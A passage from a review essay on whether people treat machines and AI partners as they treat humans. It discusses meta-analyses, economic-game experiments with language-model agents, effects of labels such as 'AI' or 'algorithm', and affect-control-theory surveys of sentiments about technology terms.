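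The table shows the main results. The last column gives the share of the variation between results that is due to real differences between studies rather than chance.

| Response | *g* | 95% confidence interval | Studies | Real variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency attributed to partner | -0.71 | -1.16 to -0.25 | 11 | 95% |
| Prosocial behaviour | -0.65 | -0.82 to -0.48 | 9 | 22% |
| Responsibility attributed to partner | -0.51 | -0.72 to -0.30 | 12 | 82% |
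| Perceived competence | -0.46 | -0.61 to -0.30 | 23 | 78% |
| Moral engagement | -0.38 | -0.48 to -0.27 | 8 | 0% |
| Perceived likeability | -0.35 | -0.54 to -0.16 | 28 | 88% |
| Social presence | -0.28 | -0.52 to -0.05 | 9 | 68% |
| Behavioural trust | -0.02 | -0.16 to 0.12 | 18 | 61% |
| Social alignment | 0.00 | -0.10 to 0.09 | 22 | 33% |

Prosocial behaviour means voluntarily helping or benefiting someone. In a dictator game, for example, one player receives money and decides how much to give a partner, who has no say. People shared less with machines than with other people. The effect size (*g* = -0.65) means that the average person with a machine partner was less generous than about 74 per cent of people with a human partner. Moral engagement, which covers moral acts and intentions as well as feelings such as guilt, was also weaker towards machines. People attributed less agency, the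 capacity to act intentionally, to machines.

Behavioural trust means taking a risk on a partner or relying on it under uncertainty. Social alignment includes taking a partner's advice, moving in time with it and keeping a suitable distance from it. The average difference between responses to machines and to people is close to zero for both, and the intervals include only small effects. Zhou and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a difference and no difference. These favoured no difference by about 13 to 1 for behavioural trust and 19 to 1 for social alignment.

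People also performed tasks equally well with both kinds of partner and revealed a similar amount about themselves. They reported similar satisfaction, although the satisfaction results varied widely across studies.

The results for prosocial behaviour contradict the strong reading. There are only nine studies, but their results agree fairly well, and even the end of the interval nearest zero is a medium-sized difference. The weak reading is unaffected, because someone who gives a robot less than they would give a person may still give it something.

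The rows near zero support the strong reading less than they seem to. The researchers had matched the partners' performance, so a sensible participant would take advice as readily from one as from the other. A driver may follow a satnav as readily as a passenger's directions without treating the satnav as a person. Equal responses are better evidence of social treatment when the response would make no sense towards a tool. Guilt and generosity come closest to such responses, and people showed less of both towards machines.

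### Useful partners that matter less

Zhou and colleagues conclude that people value capable machines as much as humans as a means to get what they want (instrumental value), but less for their own sake (intrinsic value). On this account, people rely on a good machine because that serves their own interests, but share less with it because they care less about what happens to it.

The results from economic games fit this account. Besides the dictator game, researchers use games in which each player's result depends on what the other does, so a player can gain by cooperating. In these games, the difference between responses to machines and to people was only -0.09, and the interval included zero. People apparently considered a machine's likely moves much as they would a person's, but were less willing to give it money without getting anything back.

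However, the studies didn't measure value directly. Participants may keep the money because a program cannot spend it, or because they suspect that any gift would go back to the experimenter. They might then be correctly applying the ordinary rule about sharing, which concerns partners who can benefit. This would still count against the strong reading, but it would not show that people are callous towards machines.

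The contrast also depends on how the researchers sorted the games. They had no published protocol and chose the categories after reading the studies, though before running any meta-analysis. One researcher did most of the sorting, and two others checked a random 15 per cent. Another team might have sorted some of the economic games differently.

People seem to care a little about machines for their own sake. Zhou and colleagues cite experiments with Cyberball, a computer game in which players throw a ball to one another and can leave someone out. When others left out a computer player, participants made up for it, but less than they did for a human.

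### When the gap closes

Ratings of liking and competence vary so much between studies that their averages are a poor guide. Zhou and colleagues looked for features of the studies that could explain this variation. People liked machines less than humans, and thought them less competent, when the two looked different. When the two looked the same, neither gap was statistically significant. This suggests that part of the disadvantage comes from looking like a robot rather than from being a machine. Researchers run experiments that change only the partner's label to separate these two effects.

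The gap in competence was larger for robots than for virtual agents, and larger face to face than through a computer. People also credited machines with much less agency than humans when they met in person, but not reliably less through a computer. A screen may make human partners seem to have less agency, since it hides their bodies and faces.

People may judge machines more harshly when they imagine an encounter than when they have one, which could explain some of the gaps. In online studies with hypothetical scenarios, people held machines much less responsible than humans for what they did. In laboratory studies with live interaction, the difference was not significant. The hypothetical studies were all online and the live ones all in laboratories, so the analysis can't tell whether the live interaction or the laboratory made the difference. People also rated machines as worse at relating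 to others in written scenarios, but not reliably worse in real-time interactions.

People were more satisfied with a machine opponent than with a human one, so they do not respond to machines exactly as they do to people. One possible reason is that losing is less unpleasant when the winner cannot gloat.

No participant characteristic, such as age, gender or living in a Western country, reliably changed the results. But most studies came from Western countries and East Asia, and none came from Africa or South America, so the results are weak evidence that the pattern is universal. The researchers also had too few studies to test several factors at once, so they tested each one separately.

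### Automatic and deliberate responses

*Immersive virtual environment technology as a methodological tool for social psychology* (Blascovich and colleagues, 2002) offers another explanation of why some responses match and others don't. It proposes a general model of how people influence one another in virtual reality, now known as the threshold model of social influence. The model distinguishes avatars, figures that users believe represent a real person, from agents, which users believe a program controls.

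Blascovich and Beall (2010), in *Digital Immersive Virtual Environments and Instructional Computing*, describe four factors in how much a virtual figure influences people. The first two are how far the user believes that a mind is behind the figure and how realistically the figure communicates, which depends more on movement than on looks. The figure begins to influence people once these two together cross a threshold, so more of one can make up for less of the other. Even a crude avatar controlled by a person can influence people, whereas a figure known to be a program may need to be almost perfectly realistic.

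The third factor is whether the response is automatic or deliberate. Users flinch about equally at a sudden virtual punch whether they think a person or a program controls the figure throwing it. People also keep a polite distance from figures they know to be programs. For such automatic responses, Blascovich and Beall write, "agency appears irrelevant". The fourth factor is how much the encounter matters to the user. The more it matters, the more realistic an agent has to be to influence deliberate behaviour.

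The model therefore predicts that automatic responses will be the same for machines and people, while deliberate ones will often be weaker for machines. The table partly fits this prediction. Social alignment includes fairly automatic behaviours, such as keeping a distance and moving in time with a partner, and it shows no gap between machines and people. Splitting money is deliberate, and it shows a large gap. But social alignment also includes taking advice, which people usually do deliberately. Relying on a partner when something is at stake is deliberate too, and it matters to the person doing it, so the model would suggest a gap in behavioural trust, where there was almost none.

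The results in the table are better explained by whose interests are at stake than by whether the machines were realistic enough to cross the threshold. People respond to machines as they do to humans when the response helps themselves, but fall short of that when it would mainly help the partner. Pooled averages can't rule out that the machines in the trust studies crossed the threshold, but that explanation would also have to account for why those in the generosity studies did not.

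Some evidence also counts against the claim about automatic responses. *A Systematic Review of Social Presence* describes an experiment by Lim and Reeves in which players of a computer game showed more physiological arousal when they thought their opponent was a person rather than a program. Arousal is hardly deliberate, so even an automatic response seems to have depended on what players believed about their opponent. In the same review, only about half the studies found that people felt more social presence with a partner they believed to be human, which suggests that the effect of this belief depends heavily on the situation.

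Researchers could test the threshold model against the account based on intrinsic value by measuring an automatic reaction to the partner's welfare, such as wincing when someone hits the partner. The threshold model predicts equal wincing for robots and people, while the intrinsic-value account predicts less for robots.

### Customers

*Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) pooled 943 effects from 327 studies of how customers respond to robots, chatbots and algorithms doing work that an employee might do. The overall correlation was -0.127, which corresponds to a *g* of about -0.26, a small disadvantage for machines.

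The pattern resembles the one in the matched studies. Customers thought machines much less humanlike than employees (-0.380, or about -0.8 on the *g* scale), less warm (-0.227) and somewhat less competent (-0.135). They judged the company only slightly less favourably when it used a machine (-0.074). For customers' behaviour, such as choosing an adviser or buying something, the average effects ranged from -0.038 to -0.014, and none differed significantly from zero.

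Gelbrich and colleagues conclude that customers may be sceptical of machines but treat them like human staff when buying. That is a reasonable summary, but only 30 per cent of the studies involved real interactions, while the others asked people to respond to scenarios. The estimate for behaviour towards the firm is also compatible with a small effect of roughly 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. The researchers did not require the machine and the employee to behave alike, so their results are a better guide to what happens when a company replaces staff than to how people respond to a machine as such.

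They also found that the disadvantage depended on the machine and the task. A human name helped robots and chatbots, while a more humanlike look helped robots but tended to harm chatbots. Algorithms did nearly as well as people at practical tasks, but worse in expert roles such as a doctor's. The gap between human staff and all three kinds of machine was smaller when the news was bad, perhaps because customers take a machine's refusal less personally.

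In embarrassing situations, such as buying an antifungal treatment, chatbots did better than human staff, with a predicted advantage of 0.281. The researchers attribute this to customers not expecting a machine to judge them. The result is hard to reconcile with the strong reading, since shame is a thoroughly social response and customers seem to feel less of it with a chatbot. It also fits poorly with the idea that people forget they are dealing with a machine, because here customers value knowing that they are.

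### Partners that can hold a conversation

Zhou and colleagues finished their literature search in February 2024, and none of the studies they included used generative AI. Many of the machines followed fixed rules or had a hidden human operator. The researchers expect that longer, more personal contact with language models may narrow the gap in how people perceive machines and other people, but perhaps not the gap in moral concern.

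Two experiments from 2026 bear on this question, and both used the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. People have often cooperated less with machines than with humans in such games, a pattern researchers call the machine penalty.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, had 1,152 people play ten rounds, each with a new partner. Players exchanged messages before choosing whether to cooperate, and knew whether their partners were humans or machines. People cooperated with "fair" agents, which balanced their own interests with the common good, almost as much as with other humans (*d* = -0.11, not significant). They cooperated much less with agents that always cooperated (*d* = -0.52), apparently because some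 people took advantage of these agents.

Participants cooperated with fair agents as much as with human partners, and rated the agents as more likeable and trustworthy. But they thought the agents were less capable of feeling than humans, and broke promises to them more often. This is close to what Zhou and colleagues expected. The agents did not play exactly like the human partners, though, so their high ratings may reflect better behaviour.

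In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play the same partner repeatedly, without knowing when the game would end. People cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49 per cent of rounds without communication and in 84 per cent after a single chat at the start. When players could chat before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person, though the difference was marginally significant and faded by the last games.

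Their strategies differed more clearly. The most common strategy against a human was tit for tat, which repeats the partner's last move, while the most common against the AI was unconditional cooperation. This may not mean that players were more generous to the AI, because the partners' behaviour was again not matched. The AI almost never defected first, and the two strategies look much the same when a player has no defection to retaliate against.

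Real language models may also be worse partners than the scripted machines in the matched studies. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), pairs of players communicated about a set of abstract figures over 50 turns. Pairs of people and pairs of models both settled on shared names for the figures, but in mixed pairs the human often proposed a name that the model didn't adopt. Even if people are as ready to align with a machine as with a person, as the meta-analysis suggests, they may fail to do so because the machine doesn't align with them.

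People also don't apply the same norms to machines and humans. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports experiments with 2,658 people on the dictator game and the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. People thought it more acceptable to reject a generous offer from a language model than from a human, but saw no difference for low offers. The models were acting on behalf of humans, so participants may partly have been judging the person who delegated the decision.

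### Losing an AI agent

Participants in these experiments meet their partners as strangers and never see them again, so the results tell us little about how people respond to machines they have used for months. A shutdown in China offers some evidence. On 4 July 2026, users learned that Doubao, a general-purpose AI service, would discontinue the agents they had built on it, and the agents went offline on 15 July. For *After the lights go out*, Ling and Zou (2026) collected 5,372 posts about the shutdown on Weibo, a Chinese social media site, and followed 114 accounts that posted both before and after it.

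Relational language, meaning expressions of companionship, shared history, farewell or missing the agent, appeared in 27.5 per cent of these accounts' posts before the shutdown and 23.5 per cent afterwards. For every 10 percentage points more relational language in an account's posts before the shutdown, the odds that a later post was about recreating the agent were about 50 per cent higher, and the odds that it was about saving conversations were about 15 per cent higher. Both figures allow for how often the account had already raised the same subject.

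The posts are some evidence against the idea that people value machines mainly for their usefulness. In the 11 days between the announcement and the shutdown, 350 posts discussed saving records and 228 discussed moving an agent elsewhere, but only 27 discussed finding another service to do the same job. Someone who cared only about the function would presumably look for a replacement. But old conversations can also be useful, and the researchers' search terms included words about preserving and moving agents, which made such posts easier to find.

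The study also gives little evidence of how common these feelings are. People who didn't mind the shutdown had little reason to post, and 51 of the 114 accounts used no relational language before it happened. The sample included reposts and news reports, so some of the language described other people's attachments. Because only three earlier posts contained relational language, Ling and Zou could not tell whether people already wrote this way about their agents or started when they learned they would lose them. The study has no human comparison, such as posts by people whose friends had moved away, so it can show that some users write about an agent in the language of friendship, but not that they grieve for it as they would for a friend.

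## Does calling a partner a computer, a robot or an AI change how people treat it?

Shank's second question was whether people give machines shared identity labels. He called the answer "intuitive" and relied on the names that makers give their products. But affect control theory requires names for kinds of actor, and a brand name doesn't identify a kind. A better test would show people a recording of a machine at work, with the brand hidden, and ask each person to write down what it is. The more often two randomly chosen people write the same word, the more they share a label.

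Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) measured agreement in much this way in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, because programs of the time had to recognise whatever word a user typed. In five areas of computer use, two people favoured the same term for an object less than one time in five. The terms were not names for kinds of machine, and people surely agree more often on an everyday noun such as "computer". But the result shows that people who understand each other's words may still choose different ones.

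For the 2025 study *From tools to thieves*, researchers asked people what AI is like and sorted their answers into 20 main groups of metaphors. The most common comparisons were to a tool such as a calculator (10 per cent), a brain (10 per cent) and a search engine (9 per cent). Two randomly chosen people would therefore give the same kind of metaphor at most about one time in ten. A metaphor is not a name, though, and someone who compares AI to a teacher and someone who compares it to a thief may both call it "AI".

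Disagreement about names matters less if people respond to every name in the same way. To test this, researchers keep a partner's behaviour the same and change only what they call it. They may change the category (human or machine), the word for the machine, or the group or role they assign to it. These changes can have quite different effects.

### Human or machine

Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, gave 40 psychology students a mock job interview over an audio link. All heard the same ten questions in the same recorded male voice, which the researchers had distorted so that it could pass for a person or a machine. They told half the students that a person was speaking over a limited internet connection, and the other half that an artificially intelligent program was producing the voice. Afterwards, the students heard whether they had got the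 job, which the researchers had decided in advance.

A hidden camera recorded the students. Those with a "human" interviewer smiled during 13 per cent of the questions, against 8 per cent for those with a "computer". They also started talking again after seeming to finish an answer on 47 per cent of questions, against 28 per cent. Yet the two groups reported similar emotions and rated the interviewer similarly for likeability and competence. With 20 people in each group, the questionnaires could easily have missed a moderate difference, but the results still suggest that studies relying on ratings may overlook differences in behaviour.

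Aharoni and Fridlund interpret the smiles as messages to the interviewer, like the faces people make on the telephone, rather than signs of happiness. Their conclusion that only a human merits this kind of social exchange goes too far, because the students with a "computer" also smiled and filled silences, just less often. To tell whether these students were responding socially at all, the researchers would have needed another group who answered the same questions without any interviewer.

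Many students also doubted the label. On a scale from 0 (disbelief) to 1 (belief), students told that their interviewer was a computer averaged 0.90, while those told it was human averaged 0.35. If the label affects people through their beliefs about the interviewer, the experiment probably understated its effect. Aharoni and Fridlund suggest instead that the doubters treated the interviewer as human anyway.

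People are now more likely to mistake a machine for a person. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), 786 people worked by text in groups of three and then judged whether each teammate was human or AI. They judged 32 per cent of the AI teammates and 28 per cent of the human ones to be AI, so they did no better than chance. When people cannot tell from the conversation whether a partner is human, they may have only a label to rely on.

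### Closeness to a partner labelled as AI

In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026), Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues had 492 university students exchange answers to eight personal questions, such as one about their most treasured memory, with a partner. The researchers had collected the partner's answers beforehand, either from students in a laboratory or from the language model PaLM 2, which answered as student characters it had invented. They told some participants that the partner was human and others that it was an AI, regardless of the answers' real source. This comparison of labels included 334 of the participants.

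Participants then rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, with more overlap meaning greater closeness. The average rating was 4.17 when the partner was labeled human and 3.72 when it was labeled an AI, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. People also wrote less to a partner they believed to be an AI, about 182 words compared with 198. Whether the answers really came from a human or an AI made no significant difference overall.

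Closeness grew with both labels, rising between the introductions and the end of the conversation by 1.03 points with the AI label and 1.21 with the human one. This implies that more than half of the final gap existed before anyone had answered a personal question. Kleinert and colleagues reasonably compared only the final scores, because the label could already have affected the earlier ones. But the figures suggest that the AI label mainly made people start out feeling more distant.

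When the partner was labelled as human, people felt closer after reading the AI's answers than after reading the students' (4.48 against 3.85). However, the test of whether the label changed the AI's advantage was not significant, so the data do not quite establish the full title's claim that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human".

The AI's answers also fit the human label better than the AI label. Participants who knew that their partner was an AI read that it was 25 years old, was studying at university and had a treasured memory. Some of them may have felt less close to it because the life story was obviously false. They might have felt more or less close to an AI that answered as an AI, so the experiment measures the label's effect only for a partner that claims to be a student.

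### Bargaining with "AI" players

People share less money with machines than with other people, perhaps because they think a program cannot spend it. An experiment in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) bears on this explanation. It put 2,234 people into groups of three for ten rounds of bargaining. In each round, the players had to agree on how to divide 12 points, and any two could make a deal without the third. Every player was human, but the screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI". Players did not know their own labels.

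In groups with both labels, "AI" players earned about 18 per cent less per round than "Human" ones (£0.73 against £0.88). They were slightly less likely to be part of the final deal (83.5 per cent of rounds against 88.2 per cent), but most of the gap came from getting worse terms when they were included. For example, when a "Human" player faced one opponent of each kind, the opening offer averaged 3.3 points for the "Human" opponent and 2.4 for the "AI".

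The instructions told some groups that the AI was acting for itself and others that it was acting on behalf of a person. If players gave less to the AI because a program has no use for money, the gap should have been smaller when a person stood to benefit. It was £0.160 when the AI acted for itself and £0.148 when it acted for someone else. The data do not rule out a small effect, and players may have forgotten the instructions, since the screen showed only "AI". Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that people give less to an AI just to avoid waste.

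Players may instead have expected an AI to accept a low offer. They had ten rounds with the same opponents to learn that the "AI" players bargained like people, yet the gap did not clearly shrink. But the people labeled "AI" did not know why their offers were so poor, and if they accepted those offers, they would have confirmed what the others expected.

Labels make less difference when people cannot direct their behaviour at the labelled partner. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), 236 people played in groups of four, each with three people and a program that the researchers labelled either human or AI. In each of ten rounds, players decided how much of their 100 tokens to put into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. Players saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what the fourth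 player had given. The label changed average contributions by less than 5 tokens, if at all.

Mutzner and colleagues think the label had so little effect because nobody could see individual contributions. Another possible reason is that a player who wanted to give less to the AI would have had to give less to the two other people as well, whereas in the bargaining game a player could offer one opponent less than another. An experiment that showed each player's contribution but kept the common pot would help separate these explanations.

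A label may also have little effect when it repeats what people already know. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people used the same flattering chatbot, and some of them saw a banner such as "This chatbot is AI, not human." Other banners added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong. The banners changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. People who open a chatbot presumably know that it is one, so the "not human" banner only reminded them. In the experiments with a "human" interviewer or conversation partner, the label determined what people believed.

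### AI, algorithm or computer program

Even when people know they are dealing with a machine, the word for it can affect what they think of it. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) gave each of 397 people, mostly in Britain, one of ten terms that researchers use for systems that make decisions or help people make them. The terms included "algorithm", "robot", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". Participants learned nothing else about the system. They rated how familiar, complex, controllable and capable it was, how easily they could picture it, and how far it had human traits such as intentions.

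The term accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in familiarity, 36 per cent of the variation in how easily people could picture the system, and between 11 and 18 per cent of the variation in the other ratings. People attributed more human traits to "artificial intelligence" than to "computer program", and thought it harder to control. If people who see human traits in a machine also treat it more socially, two researchers who test the same software under these two names could get different results.

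The term had no significant effect on whether people thought the system would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather or diagnosing mental illness. Langer and colleagues suggest that a direct comparison with humans leads people to treat every term as meaning "not a human". If so, the choice of term may matter mostly when people haven't been prompted to compare machines with humans.

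Their second experiment, with 622 people, reused two scenarios from a well-known study by Lee, in which either a manager or an algorithm makes decisions about an employee. In one, the decision-maker judges how well the employee handles customers' calls, and in the other, it assigns maintenance work in a factory. Each participant read one scenario, with the decision-maker described either as "a manager" or by one of six terms for a machine.

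People considered decisions by an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" fairer overall than the same decisions by "artificial intelligence". They also trusted these two, and a "robot", more than "artificial intelligence". But the "sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings of any machine for evaluating calls and the worst for assigning maintenance work. The terms made no difference on a longer, seven-question measure of whether the procedure was just, perhaps because small differences cancelled out across the questions.

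Lee found that people trusted an algorithm about as much as a manager to assign work. Langer and colleagues got the same result when they called the machine a "computer program" or a "robot". When the researchers called it "artificial intelligence", an "automated system", a "sophisticated statistical model" or an "algorithm", the term Lee used, people trusted it significantly less than the manager.

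They conclude that the choice of word could decide whether a replication succeeds. The warning to researchers is right, but the evidence about the words themselves is weaker. Only about 45 people read each version of each scenario, so chance could easily have made some differences significant and others not. Using the word "algorithm" did not reproduce Lee's result, which shows that something other than the word can also change the result.

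These experiments measured how people judge a decision in a story. Langer and colleagues did not test whether people smile more at an "assistant" than at a "program", or share more money with it. The evidence on words for machines consists of ratings, while the evidence that the category matters also includes behaviour.

### A robot called Armin

A label can also place a machine in a human group, as the German and Turkish names did in Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt's experiment, *Social categorization of social robots* (2012). According to *Robot prejudice*, Jarrett's 2012 report for the British Psychological Society, 78 students saw identical pictures of a robot. Half read that it was called Armin, a typical German name, and that developers in Germany had built it. The others read that it was called Arman, a typical Turkish name, and that it came from a Turkish university.

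The students rated Armin as warmer than Arman and as having more of a mind. They also rated Armin as better designed, although the pictures were the same. They felt closer to Armin and were more willing to live with it. Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt concluded that people favour robots from their own group, just as they favour people from their own group.

But the researchers changed the robot's name and place of development together, so the ratings may reflect views of a country's engineering as well as its people. A student who expects German machines to be better made could rate Armin's design more highly without regarding the robot as a fellow German. This explains the ratings for warmth and closeness less well, though someone who admires a product may rate everything about it more highly. Repeating the experiment in Turkey would be the most useful check. If people favour their own group, Turkish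 students should prefer Arman, but if they are judging engineering, they might prefer Armin too.

Jarrett points out that the researchers did not measure the students' prejudice against Turkish people. Without that measure, it is unclear whether the students were applying an existing attitude to a machine.

Earlier research summarised in *Our Robots, Our Team* (Fraune, 2020) found that people favoured robots in their own group over robots outside it, but favoured humans in their group more than robots in it. Whether a partner belongs to the group and whether it is a human or a robot therefore seem to have separate effects.

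### Autonomous, sentient or both

Companies describe some AI systems as agents that work by themselves and others as companions that respond to feelings. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of such descriptions in four experiments with 2,702 American adults. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary assistant that does calculations and looks up information.

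The researchers described Corion as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. When a cool breeze entered the room, the autonomous Corion turned itself on and decided to read about wind instead of doing calculations, while the sentient Corion felt intense pleasure. All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime, and they answered questions about Corion and about AI in general.

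Describing Corion as autonomous or as sentient made people attribute more of a mind to it, by about 1.5 standard deviations for autonomy in the first experiment and 2.1 for sentience in the second. Each description also tended to increase moral concern for AI in general, such as agreement that robots and AIs deserve respect. In the largest experiment, with 1,451 people, either description alone raised moral concern, and combining them did not reliably raise it further. Only the autonomy description consistently made AI seem more harmful. Neither description consistently changed support for banning advanced AI.

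Pauketat and colleagues pooled all their measures and report an average effect of 0.90 standard deviations for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy. These averages overstate the effect of the descriptions. Much of the average comes from questions about Corion's mind, and people who agree that Corion has feelings may only be recalling what they just read. The effects on moral concern were far smaller. In the largest experiment, each description explained only 1 or 2 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

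A reader also learns much more from seven sentences about what a machine can do than from a label. A user who sees the word "companion" might imagine something like the sentient Corion, or might just think of marketing. The fourth experiment suggests that a word may add little to a full description. The researchers labelled the descriptions with the words "autonomy" and "sentience" in the first three experiments but not in the fourth, and most of the results stayed the same. Langer and colleagues' participants, who saw large differences between terms, had only the term to go on.

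## Do people in one culture share the same feelings about names for machines?

Langer and colleagues found that people think differently of a system when it is called "artificial intelligence" rather than a "computer program". Shank's third question was whether members of a culture share sentiments about such labels. This matters because if half a country admired robots and the other half dreaded them, the average sentiment would match almost nobody's.

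Researchers record sentiments in dictionaries that give each word an average score for evaluation, potency and activity. *EPA dictionary data*, the catalogue of the actdata software package, describes 40 such dictionaries, most of which cover kinds of people and the things people do to one another. The main evidence on machines comes from three surveys by Shank and his co-workers, which covered 80 technology terms, 25 general labels and 69 well-known technologies.

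### How researchers make a dictionary

The first step is to choose the words. For a survey in 1975, Heise went through a 906-page English dictionary entry by entry, as he describes in *Surveying Cultures* (2010). He ended up with 650 names for kinds of people and 600 verbs for things one person can do to another.

Raters then see one word at a time above the three scales, with adjectives such as "bad, awful" and "good, nice" at their ends. The middle of each scale means neutral, and the steps outward mean slightly, quite, extremely and infinitely. Someone who finds robots quite good, extremely powerful and neither quiet nor noisy would rate them 2, 3 and 0.

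Rating 1,500 words takes seven to ten hours, so researchers usually give each person a random share. In a survey that Heise ran from 2002 to 2004, mostly at Indiana University, each student rated 100 words. For *Affective meanings of 1,469 Bengali concepts* (2016), Mukherjee and Heise instead had 40 people in Calcutta rate the whole list over one to three weeks. Researchers commonly shuffle the words and scales and vary which end of a scale is on the left, so that tiredness or a habit of clicking on one side doesn't skew the ratings of particular words. Raters can skip words they don't know. Researchers discard data from people who plainly weren't trying and average the rest.

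Each average comes from only a few dozen people. To work out how many are needed, Heise compared the differences between words with the differences between people rating the same word. With *n* raters, the reliability of the averages is

reliability = V / (V + E/*n*)

where V is the variance between words and E is the variance between ratings of one word. Activity is the hardest scale to measure, with a V of 1.07 and an E of 3.15. One person's ratings therefore have a reliability of 1.07/4.22, or 0.25. With 26 people, E/*n* falls to 0.12 and the reliability rises to 0.90, the level Heise wanted on all three scales. Evaluation would need only about nine people, because words differ more in how good they seem.

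An average from 26 people has a standard error of about a third of a point on the activity scale, so the true average could easily be half a point higher or lower. That is precise enough to distinguish "doctor" from "robber", but not two words that people feel similarly about.

Many of the raters are students, and none of these samples is representative of a country. Heise replied that such complaints apply the standards of an opinion poll to a different kind of study. Polls measure how people differ, but a study of a culture looks for what its members have in common, which a few people who know the culture well can report. If one member of a traditional society reports that fathers are usually husbands, others will say the same, so there is little point in asking a thousand of them.

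That reply is reasonable for words like "father", but it assumes the agreement that Shank was trying to establish for machines. High reliability doesn't establish that agreement either. A reliability of 0.90 means that another 26 people from the same pool would give similar average ratings, which can happen even if they disagree with each other. If opinion on robots were split evenly between +4 and -4, repeated surveys would produce averages near zero.

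Heise used a stricter test. He correlated every rater's scores with every other rater's and measured how much of the similarity a single pattern could explain. For evaluation, the main pattern was typically 22 times as large as the next one, which is strong evidence of a shared view, but for potency and activity it was only about five times as large. Some students had apparently used these two scales as further measures of good and bad. For example, they rated a gunman as weak (-2.39 on average), while students at the other extreme rated him as very powerful (3.61). Mukherjee and Heise found the same habit in Calcutta. None of the three surveys about machines reports this test, so their evidence of agreement is less direct.

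### Shank's three tests

In 2008, Shank had 174 students each rate 40 of the 80 terms. He defined technology broadly, so the list included computers, websites, minivans, missiles and artificial limbs.

He first tested whether people disagreed more about these terms than about human identities. The table gives the standard deviations he compared, which he used to measure how far people's ratings of a term spread around its average. The last row gives Heise's estimate of the same spread for the words in the Indiana survey.

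| Ratings | Evaluation | Potency | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology terms, men | 1.61 | 1.78 | 1.81 |
| Technology terms, women | 1.46 | 1.62 | 1.66 |
| Human identities, men (Shank) | 1.56 | 1.24 | 1.09 |
| Human identities, women (Shank) | 1.72 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| Indiana survey, both sexes (Heise) | 1.62 | 1.74 | 1.77 |

Shank concluded that cultural consensus on technology terms was comparable to consensus on other terms. His figures support this for evaluation but not for the other two scales. Among men, the spread for technology terms was 44 per cent wider than for other terms on potency and 66 per cent wider on activity.

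However, Shank's standard deviations for human identities probably measure how much the words differ from one another, such as "doctor" from "robber", and not how much people disagree about a word such as "doctor". He drew them from the same Indiana survey that Heise analysed, yet Heise found a much wider spread on potency and activity. The catalogue of dictionaries lists the survey as having only averages, without standard deviations for each word, and a standard deviation calculated from those averages would show only the differences between words. Heise's figures for those differences imply standard deviations of about 1.7, 1.1 and 1.0, which are close to the ones Shank reported.

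If Heise's row is the right comparison, people disagreed about technology roughly as much as they disagree about people and their behaviour. Heise's scale was 9.6 points long and Shank's was 8. After adjusting for length, the spread for technology would be about 15 to 20 per cent wider than Heise's on all three scales. This modest gap makes Shank's conclusion more plausible than his own table does. The American dictionaries from 2015 include a standard deviation for each word, so researchers could now make the comparison properly.

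Even a spread of 1.8 points seems large on a scale from -4 to +4. For "robot", it implies that roughly a quarter of the men rated robots on the quiet side of neutral, although the men's average was on the lively side. But much of this spread may be noise. When Heise had students rate 16 terms again some weeks later, their answers changed considerably. He estimated that about two-thirds of the variance in a term's ratings came from people's inconsistency and only a third from lasting differences between them. Nobody in Shank's survey rated a term twice, so it is unclear whether feelings about machines are equally unsteady.

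Shank also looked for terms that divided his students. He counted any rating whose standard deviation exceeded 2.62, the value he gave for answers spread evenly over the nine boxes. Only seven of the 480 ratings did. The test is lenient, since a term can pass even if people agree only slightly more than if they had ticked boxes at random. It would detect a culture sharply divided over robots, but not one that had no particular view of them.

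The seven exceptions are informative. Four were about how powerful something bad is: a computer virus and a computer crash for men, and a frozen computer and a web error for women. These look like the disagreement over the gunman, where some raters marked a bad thing as weak because it was bad. If so, they concern the use of the scale more than feelings about technology. Two of the others were the evaluation of spyware, by men and by women. Men gave it -2.00 on average and women -0.17, both with very wide spreads, which may mean that some students didn't know what spyware was. (The seventh was men's evaluation of SUVs.)

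A wide spread can also occur when a word has two meanings, even if people agree about each of the things it names. Half of Heise's students seem to have read "to wait on someone" as serving a customer and the other half as waiting impatiently for a friend. In the most recent survey, the researchers removed "android" from their experiment because it can mean a humanlike robot or a brand of phone.

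### Old devices and regular users

Shank's second test was whether related terms had ratings that made sense together. It compared older devices with the ones that replaced them: cassette players with CD players and digital music players, video recorders with DVD players, and landlines with mobile phones. The older device scored lower on all three scales in every comparison. Men, for example, rated a cassette player -0.93 for evaluation, -2.30 for potency and -2.80 for activity, a CD player 0.84, -0.65 and -0.16, and a digital music player 3.15, 1.56 and 2.38. Shank interpreted this as people seeing technologies as less good, powerful and lively as they become obsolete.

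The pattern is clear, but it comes from a single survey of different devices, and it would look the same if cassette players had always seemed less powerful than digital ones. It is also weak evidence of consensus, because averages can fall into a sensible order even when individuals differ widely. Men's evaluations of the cassette player had a standard deviation of 2.37, one of the largest on the list, so many of them still liked it.

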